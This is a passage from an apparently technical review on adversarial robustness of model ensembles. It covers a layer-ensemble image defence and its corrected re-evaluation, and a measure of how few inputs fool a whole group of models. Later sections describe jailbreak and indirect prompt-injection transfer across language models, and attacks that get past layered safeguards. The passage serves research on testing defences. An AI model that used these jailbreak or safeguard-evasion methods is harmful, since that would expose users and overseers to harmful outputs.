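The repeated tests are hard to interpret. With starting points at 8/255, the attack left a two-member ADP ensemble of ResNet-20 networks 37.3% accurate. AutoAttack at the same budget left it 17.3% accurate, so the first attack was far from finding the worst case. With starting points at 16/255, even a single adversarially trained network fell to 4.9% accuracy, below its 16.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The test may have counted some images that were still more than 8/255 from the original. That would be a fault in the scoring, not in the choice of starting point.

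### When low transfer is worth having

A joint attack needs every member's gradients, or good substitutes for them. Ravikumar and colleagues argue that in most real settings attackers can't see a model's parameters, and they select members for low transfer with such attackers in mind. In their tests, transfer fell a good deal when members differed in architecture or in how coarsely they rounded the input, but different random seeds had no effect. A defender can vary the architecture and the rounding without a special training method.

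If an attacker has only one member, low transfer protects a majority vote well and an averaged ensemble fairly well. But an ensemble that picks a member at random is still vulnerable whenever it picks the one the attacker has.

The evidence that low transfer helps against attackers who have none of the members is favourable but less direct. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that LOTOS improved accuracy on examples from outside models, but it also helped on images with non-adversarial noise. White-box rankings also may not hold in this setting. When Bui and colleagues used PGD examples from an undefended model at 8/255, ADP was 75.6% accurate and CCE-RM 74.5%, so CCE-RM lost the lead it had under joint attack.

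This protection weakens if the attacker can build substitutes similar to the members, so a test of this threat should include joint attacks on substitute ensembles trained with the same method as the target. Given the findings of *Defense That Attacks*, some substitutes should be adversarially trained, because adversarial examples from ordinary networks may be the easiest to resist.

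## A case in full: an ensemble made from one network's layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made an ensemble from the layers of a single ResNet152, a deep convolutional network. They measured very little transfer of attacks between the layers and built a defence on that finding. Its reported robustness was close to or above that of the best adversarially trained classifiers. In a re-evaluation a few months later, the defence lost most of that robustness, and the re-evaluation itself then needed a correction.

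### The layer matrix

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Normally only the last layer's activations produce a prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and trained a separate linear CIFAR-10 classifier on the activations of each layer they read out. These layers are numbered 0 to 53, so the ensemble has 54 members and its full matrix has 2,916 entries.

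Each row of the matrix comes from attacking one layer's classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and recording every layer's accuracy on the attacked images. Accuracy fell to 0% at the attacked layer, which is a self-attack rate of 100%. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly harmed other layers in the same group. The matrix therefore has three blocks along its diagonal, and the 54 layers behave more like three ensemble members than 54.

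A separate test used 128 attacks on the network's final output, each aimed at a chosen wrong class. The probability of that class rose only in the last few layers, and accuracy at the other layers fell only slightly. For example, if an attack made the network label a dog as a car, the middle layers' classifiers mostly still labelled it a dog.

This is surprising, because every later layer computes its activations from the earlier ones. A likely explanation is that a linear classifier for ten classes uses only a few directions in a space of many thousands of activations. An attack on an early layer can push the activations along those directions, which the rest of the network may barely use. An attack on the last layer can start as a change too small to disturb the early classifiers and grow as it passes through the network.

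Accuracy on unaltered images rises from the early layers to the late ones, so each layer's accuracy under attack has to be compared with its own accuracy on unaltered images. The members that resist an attack on the final output therefore include the weakest classifiers in the ensemble, while the most accurate ones fail together.

Transfer is not always low between classifiers that share a network. *NEO-KD* (2023) studies multi-exit networks, which have classifiers at several depths so that they can stop early and save computation. It describes how an attack on one exit also harms all the others because they share weights. The results may differ because the weights and exits of multi-exit networks are trained together, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan added their classifiers to a network that was already trained.

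### The defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that attacking all the layers at once would require a change that was consistent across them, which should be much harder than fooling only the last layer. Their defence combines the layers' predictions and changes the network's input.

The input change replaces each 32 × 32 image with four versions that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The defence scales the smaller ones back up and stacks all four, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The network learns to classify the whole stack at once.

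The rule for combining predictions, CrossMax, is meant to stop a few overconfident members from deciding the result. It works on each member's raw class scores:

1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median across members, and predict the class with the highest median.

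In the invented example below, the correct class is cat and an attacker has fooled member 3.

| Scores for cat, dog, ship | Original | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, 0, −5 |
| Member 2 | 5, 1, 2 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| Member 3 (fooled) | 1, 0, 13 | −12, −13, 0 | −12, −10, 0 |

Averaging the original scores gives 4.0 for cat, 1.3 for dog and 5.3 for ship, so the ensemble predicts ship. The medians after step 2 are 0, −1 and −3, so CrossMax predicts cat. Raising member 3's ship score from 13 to 113 would not change those medians.

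A plain median of the original scores would also have picked cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested what the two subtractions add, using ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks and a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with a plain median, 22% with both subtractions, and 0% with the subtractions in reverse order.

CrossMax may produce that gain by making the ensemble harder to fool, or only by making its gradients harder to use. In the example, the final ship score of −3 is member 2's original ship score minus its cat score, so the gradient of that final score contains no information about how to fool member 1. The final cat score is fixed at 0 until the members' rankings change, so its gradient is zero. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present the shifting choice of member as an advantage, because the attacker's target keeps changing. But this shifting can make a gradient attack fail even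 when a perturbation that fools the ensemble exists.

The ensembles of layers used the third-highest score instead of the median because the layers are not equally good. (One test used the second-highest.) No score can be above 0 after step 2, so a wrong class gets the maximum score of 0 once three layers rank it first. It then at least ties with the correct class, even if dozens of other layers still classify the image correctly.

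### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with perturbations of up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. None of the first three models in the table used adversarial training.

| Model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
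| One network with multi-resolution input | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| Its layers combined with CrossMax | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such ensembles combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Best model on the public leaderboard | not given | 73.7% | not given | 42.7% |

The paper's headline figures of about 72% and 48% thus come from three ensembles of layers from separate training runs. Light adversarial training raised them to about 78% and 51%. Fort wrote in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a post about the work, that the defence matched or exceeded the best known robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

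The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its 95% margin of sampling error is large, about ±8 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 figure comes from 512 images and has a margin of about ±4 points, so most of its lead over the leaderboard could be due to chance.

How the paper counts a success matters even more. It describes robust accuracy as the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly when they are fed back to it. But the same results table lists lower accuracies for the suite's individual attacks. For the three combined ensembles, the accuracy listed for the last attack is 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The gap is probably due to the network's randomness, which means it can misclassify an image during the attack and classify it correctly on a later run. By the lower figure, the CIFAR-100 model would be behind the leaderboard's best model instead of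 ahead of it.

### Warning signs in the original paper

One experiment came close to directly testing the layer matrix's implications. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers of an ordinary ResNet152, without the multi-resolution input, and attacked the combination. When they averaged the layers' scores, robust accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation size of around 3/255, as it did for the last layer alone. When they used CrossMax instead, some robust accuracy remained at 5/255.

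The averaged ensemble failed at less than half the budget used for the matrix, even though attacks at that larger budget had barely transferred between early, middle and late layers. Low transfer alone had added almost no robustness. The attack may have fooled all the layers with a single perturbation, or it may have made a few late layers so confident that they outweighed the rest. CrossMax would remedy the second problem. The accuracy of each layer on these attacked images would have shown which explanation was right.

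Fort and Lakshminarayanan did check for gradient masking, by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average. On a CIFAR-100 ensemble with light adversarial training, this reduced robust accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1%. They expected masking to cause a much larger fall, and concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients by accident. The check was too narrow to support that conclusion, because it left the random noise and both subtractions in place, and either could have weakened the attack in both versions. A fall of 19 points is also what one would expect if the last step masked gradients to some extent.

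The defence also seemed convincing because of how the attacks looked. With a budget of up to 128/255, optimising a picture of a pear towards "apple" added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that a model is robust if attacks on it usually make changes that people can interpret. Such pictures show that the gradients are informative over large distances, but the robustness claim concerns changes one-sixteenth of that size.

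### The re-evaluation and its bug

Zhang and colleagues published their re-evaluation in November 2024, originally titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They tested the model that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, not the combination that had scored 72%. In the planted-example test described earlier, the attack succeeded only 60% of the time, far below the pass mark, so the high robust accuracy did not show that the model had no adversarial examples.

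To get past CrossMax, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples against a version of the model that averages its layers' predictions instead, then ran those examples on the real model. This is a transfer attack with an almost ideal substitute, since the two versions share every weight and differ only in how they combine the outputs. The examples transferred well. The full attack, which also used the methods for handling randomness described earlier, reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

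Those are the corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce that result with his own code, which tracked the size of every perturbation, and got different results, so he examined the evaluators' code and found an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes it.

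The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, and the budget bug mentioned earlier let each round change the image by a further 8 levels. Fort measured largest changes of about 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after two, three and four rounds, and the limit after 20 rounds was 160. From the sixteenth round onwards, the limit was large enough for the attack to turn any image a uniform grey.

Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the bug on 10 December 2024, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected version explains the mistake and scores the attack with a separate script. The correction raised the defence's measured accuracy from near zero to 11% and 14%, still far below the original claims.

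### Fort's reply

In his note, Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when attacks stay within the budget. He attacked a stronger version that uses all 54 layers and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' 14%, because the models differ. Both figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. Unless the true figure is well above 20%, even the stronger model's robust accuracy is less than half the 48% originally claimed and about half the 42.7% that adversarial training had achieved.

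Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. He showed an audience at the Swiss university EPFL two images that the attack had changed within the 8/255 budget, and gave them a short list of classes. Like the model, most of them saw the house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label is no longer clearly correct.

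The objection is reasonable in principle, but two selected images can't show how often this happens. CIFAR images are tiny, and some are ambiguous even before an attack. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the unaltered originals, then recalculate robust accuracy without the images whose appearance had changed. Adversarially trained models would need the same test, because attacks on them can alter meaningful features too.

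Later work has used the multi-resolution idea to generate images. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimise image components at many resolutions together and report that this avoids the noise-like patterns an ordinary attack produces, though they have no full theory of why it works. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the technique, with components from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, because images optimised without such constraints depend on the quirks of one model and transfer poorly.

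The method can therefore strengthen transfer attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already used it to alter a photograph of a turtle until OpenCLIP, a public model that matches images with text, matched it to "a cannon". Three of four commercial AI systems described a cannon when the budget was 30/255, but all four still described a turtle at 20/255. An attack of this kind could be a useful addition to a cross-model matrix, where plain PGD may find too little transfer.

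### The missing row

The re-evaluation does not contradict the layer matrix. Attacks on one layer of an ordinary ResNet152 do mostly transfer only to layers in the same part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore suggest treating disagreement between layers as a warning sign that someone may have tampered with an image. That should work against attackers who target only the final output, but an attacker who knows about the check can try to fool the layers together.

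The mistake was to treat low transfer as evidence that the layers would be hard to fool together. Each row of the matrix comes from an attack that was not designed to find a failure the layers share. The matrix was also measured on a different model from the defended network, which had a different input, added noise and further training. Any of these changes could affect how its layers fail.

The missing row would come from a joint attack on the defended network. PGD would raise the average loss of all the layers' classifiers, averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise. The researchers would then test the saved examples on each layer, on the average of the layers, and on the complete CrossMax ensemble. There are three informative outcomes:

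- If early, middle and late layers all fail on the same images, they share weaknesses that the single-layer attacks missed.
- If only the late layers fail, and CrossMax still gives the right answer where averaging doesn't, then CrossMax is providing real protection against overconfident members.
- If CrossMax fails more often on these examples than under a direct attack, the direct attack is too weak and its robust accuracy is an overestimate.

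Zhang and colleagues' result with the averaged version matches the last of these. Determining how many layers each example fooled would require the layer-by-layer results.

*NEO-KD* makes this kind of comparison for multi-exit networks. On CIFAR-10, it attacked each of three exits separately and kept the example that most raised the average loss across the exits. An adversarially trained network averaged 45.9% accuracy across its exits on these examples. A joint attack on all three exits reduced the average to 40.0%, and accuracy fell at every exit. Part of the difference may arise because the network had trained on examples of the first kind. The paper's own method, which discourages the exits from favouring the same wrong classes, raised the two averages to 48.3% and 44.2%, so the difference was smaller but remained.

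Attacking the layers of one network jointly takes much less computation than attacking separate networks jointly, because a single backward pass gives the gradient of the layers' combined loss. Adding the row for the joint attack to the 54-layer matrix would have taken little more computation than attacking the last layer.

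## Counting shared weaknesses across larger groups of models

A cross-model matrix for 54 members contains 2,862 transfer rates, but counting how often three or more members fail together still takes the stored per-input results. For the example made from input n against member i, the number of members fooled is

c_i(n) = Σⱼ w_ij(n),

where the sum includes the source. The average of this count over all inputs is the sum of row i of the matrix.

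### Failures per input

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues count ordinary mistakes in a table with a row for each input and a column for each model. They call it a systemic failure when every model gets an input wrong. In their example, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten good job candidates, so the error rate is 20% whichever two they reject. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if each company rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least two offers.

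In one dataset, three commercial speech-recognition systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, more than half of the most accurate system's errors. Improving one system at a time did little to fix these shared errors. Inputs that both of the other systems had got wrong made up 27% of the gains available to a system, but on average only 10% of its year-on-year gains came from them.

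Independence is a debatable baseline, because some inputs are hard for every model. Toups and colleagues did not correct for difficulty, because an input that is hard for one kind of model or person may be easy for another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the baseline or the selection of models and inputs. The raw count of joint failures doesn't depend on a baseline, so a paper should report it alongside any comparison with chance.

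Pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group of models fails together. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. On average, two systems agreed on pass or fail in about 74% of cases, compared with 67% expected by chance, yet all seven failed on 11 cases.

The number of shared weaknesses found with adversarial examples depends on the attack as well as the models. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) tested four image classifiers on 25 images. For every image and each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the classifiers, it found a small perturbation that fooled exactly that subset. An example that fools only the model it was made to attack is therefore weak evidence that the models share no weakness on that image.

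### Two groups with the same average

The invented results below come from one input and two groups of four models.

| Example made against | Models it fools in group A | Models it fools in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Model 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Model 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Model 4 | 3 and 4 | 4 |

Each group has 4 successes among its 12 off-diagonal entries, or 33%. An attacker with only these examples needs two of them to fool every model in group A, but only one in group B. The row averages show this difference here because model 1's example in group B fools all the other models, but they may not show it when averaged over many inputs. If each of the four models is equally often the source of such an example, every row in group B averages 33% too.

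A matrix is still useful for sorting a large group into families. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured transfer in both directions between 69 ImageNet classifiers and used the results to divide them into ten clusters. Converted back from a logarithm, their similarity scores correspond to a typical transfer rate of about 69% between ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their starting weights, and about 15% between the 69 architectures.

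Choosing ensemble members from more clusters reduced the number of unaltered images that every member got wrong, but the gain over choosing at random was small. Ensembles of five models from five different clusters made 14.1% fewer errors than their average member, compared with 14.0% for five random models and 12.6% for five from one cluster.

### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turn the question behind the four-model example into a measure. They ask how many different inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of M models. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) at coverage 1 − δ is

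SAR = k*/M,

where k* is the smallest number of allowed alterations of one original input that together fool at least a share 1 − δ of the models. A model counts as fooled if any of the inputs fools it. SAR is 1/M if a single input is enough and 1 if every model needs its own.

If the examples in the table were the only allowed inputs, SAR at full coverage would be 0.5 for group A and 0.25 for group B. At half coverage it would be 0.25 for both. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore plot SAR over a range of coverage levels.

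Finding k* is a version of the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item in a list. Here the items are the models, and each allowed input corresponds to the set of models it fools. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, and here the sets are also unknown until an attack finds them. The researchers use a greedy estimate:

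1. Run a joint attack on all the models not yet fooled.
2. Record which models the resulting input fools, and remove them from the list.
3. If it fools none, attack one remaining model alone, and drop that model if this fails too.
4. Repeat until the inputs cover the required share or no models remain.

A greedy search can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose one input fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 4, 5 and 6, and a third fools 1, 2, 4 and 5. The search picks the third input first because it fools the most models, then needs both of the others to fool models 3 and 6. It therefore uses three inputs, although the first two alone fool all six models.

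The researchers prove a limit on this excess. Let τ be the number of models to cover. Let α describe the joint attack's quality, so that each input it finds fools at least a fraction α of the number of remaining models that the best allowed input would fool. The estimate k̂ then satisfies

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k*.

For eight models, full coverage and a perfect attack (α = 1), the factor is about 3.1. If the true minimum is three inputs, the bound is nine, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of models. The bound is more informative for large groups with a few widely shared weaknesses.

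The estimate can't be below the true minimum, because the inputs it counts cover the group. A weak attack can therefore only overestimate the minimum, which makes the group look safer than it is. If one input could fool all eight models but the attack finds only an input that fools five and another that fools the remaining three, the estimate is two instead of one. Nobody can observe α, and the researchers note that no efficient attack can guarantee an α above zero in general unless an NP-hard problem can be solved efficiently.

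SAR is also set to 1 when no collection of inputs reaches the required coverage, so a value of 1 can mean either that every model needs a separate attack or that too few models can be fooled at all. Suppose one input fools seven of eight models and nothing fools the eighth. SAR at full coverage is then 1. If further training weakens the eighth model so that a different input fools it, SAR drops to 0.25, although the models share no more weaknesses than before. At a coverage of seven models, SAR is 0.125 in both cases. A drop that appears only at full coverage may therefore result from a change in just one model.

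### Shared teachers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested three groups of 20 MNIST classifiers. The networks in the least diverse group differed only in their starting weights. Those in the middle group also differed in training data and regularisation, and those in the most diverse group differed in architecture too. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the most diverse group had a much higher SAR than the others, and its SAR stayed highest at larger budgets. The researchers describe their groups as similar in individual robustness but list no figures for these three, so some of the difference could arise because the most diverse group's members are individually harder to fool.

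They then trained the 20 most diverse networks on 240,000 handwritten digits labelled by a single teacher network, a method called distillation. Afterwards, substantially fewer inputs were needed to fool 85% of the group, but attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before.

The language-model experiments measure jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The experiments used two groups of models, one with five Qwen models and one Llama, and the other with eight models from five developers. The researchers trained both groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus. The table gives the mean number of inputs needed per harmful request.

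| Models to fool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All of the eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

For the six models, nearly all of the fall came with the second teacher, and for the eight models most of it came with the first. Neither teacher was consistently worse. The researchers report the same trend with other attack methods. (The paper names both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 as the second teacher, and its appendix gives both 100 and 25 as the number of requests for this attack. The averages are possible with 100 requests but not with 25.)

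The fall at half coverage in the eight-model group is the more convincing result, because one or two resistant models can't produce it. But distillation may also have made each model easier to fool. A model that complies with the unaltered request counts as compromised without any attack, so weaker refusals alone can reduce the count.

They report individual robustness for a separate group of ten small language models. After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. The larger and earlier fall in SAR supports the idea that the models' weaknesses became more alike, but the two percentages are hard to compare because SAR moves in steps. For example, an attacker who must fool nine of the ten models needs two inputs if the best single input fools eight, but only one if it fools nine.

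The experiments also do not separate the teacher's influence from that of the training data. The digit networks started from different samples of MNIST, then all trained on the same 240,000 images. A control could use the same images with a different teacher for each network, but the paper reports none for either digits or language models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) give more direct evidence that a teacher passes on weaknesses in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained three student models on other models' answers to harmless requests, mixed with the students' own refusals of harmful ones. Jailbreaks that worked on a student worked better on its teacher after this training than before, even though the student had never seen the teacher answer a harmful request. Two students of one teacher plausibly become more alike for the same reason, but the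 experiment didn't test that.

Models can share an origin in several ways, and some matter more than others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair, it correlated the two models' rates of failing to refuse each prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
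|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

All 150 models had the same kind of safety training. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one base model several times would probably have nearly identical weaknesses. Repeating the pretraining with a new random seed would add some diversity, though the gain may be modest. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. The prompts were fixed in advance, so a joint attack might find more shared weaknesses.

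### From a group of models to one combined output

SAR suits attacks where the attacker can send different inputs to different models, such as separate products built on related models. An ensemble gives every member the same input and returns one answer. Suppose an ensemble has nine members, and three inputs each fool a different three of them. In a second ensemble of nine, one input fools seven members and two other inputs each fool one of the remaining two. If these are the fewest inputs that cover each ensemble, SAR at full coverage is 0.33 for both. However, none of the three inputs to the first ensemble fools enough members to change a majority vote, while one input to the second fools seven of the nine.

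For a majority vote, the useful figure is SAR at the smallest coverage that forms a majority, which is five of nine members in this case. If that SAR equals 1/M, one input can fool a majority. For an ensemble that picks a member at random, the useful figure is the largest share of members that any single input fools.

For a majority to be wrong, the models also have to choose the same wrong answer, and language models often do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. In *ClinEdge*, a majority of the seven systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. Voting may not make sense for longer answers, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness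 of Large Language Models* recommends voting mainly for tasks with a fixed set of outputs.

Safeguards around a language model give yes-or-no verdicts, so they are easier to combine. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven of them and separated three questions that researchers often confuse:

- Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker writes new text for each one?
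- Does the same text get past several safeguards?
- How often does an attacker who targets the complete system succeed?

Per-input counts measure whether one text gets past several members, but only a joint attack tests the complete system. SAR allows several texts, so a low SAR at full coverage doesn't guarantee that any single text defeats the complete system.

For two safeguards that a text passes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that it passes both is

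p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each safeguard lets 30% through, both let 9% through when ρ is 0 and 21.6% when ρ is 0.6.

Two safeguards can have a high correlation without sharing a flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs, because some harmful responses are easier to elicit than others. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Repeating an attack on one model would be an equally useful control for a group of models.

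### What counts as a success for a language model

An ℓ∞ budget has no direct equivalent for text. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use one attack that adds a limited amount of text to the request and another that rewrites the request completely. Counts from the two attacks cover different sets of allowed inputs, so SAR is comparable between groups only under the same attack.

Language models can also answer the same input differently each time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded once against one of 13 leading models and built a matrix of how often attacks from each model succeeded on every model. Many attacks failed when repeated on their own source model, so even the diagonal, where source and target are the same, was below 100%. The matrix was also strongly asymmetric. Attacks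 that had succeeded against the most robust model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks from the more vulnerable models rarely worked on the most robust ones. Selection explains part of this asymmetry, since only unusually strong attacks get into a robust model's row.

When a model gives several answers to one input, the scoring rule can greatly change the result. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers and recorded both the average harmfulness score and the highest. If one answer were fully harmful and the other nine harmless, the average would be 0.1 and the highest would be 1. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid the problem by making each model always give the same answer to the same input, but their counts may understate the risk from an attacker who can retry.

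Most studies use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with human majority votes. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the answers that people judged harmful, and people judged 83.5% of the answers it flagged to be harmful. Three general chat models used as judges flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

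Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, whose false alarms weaken the guarantee that their estimate is an upper bound. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer, the search counts that model as fooled and may stop too early, so the estimate can fall below the true minimum. Retries make a false alarm more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that the attack that appears strongest can turn out to be the weakest after correcting for false alarms.

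The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge. Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges inflate transfer rates in particular, because they count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

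Distillation can change a model's writing style as well as what it refuses, and a judge may make more mistakes on the new style. To rule out these mistakes as the cause of a fall in SAR, researchers would need people to label a sample of each model's answers from before and after distillation.
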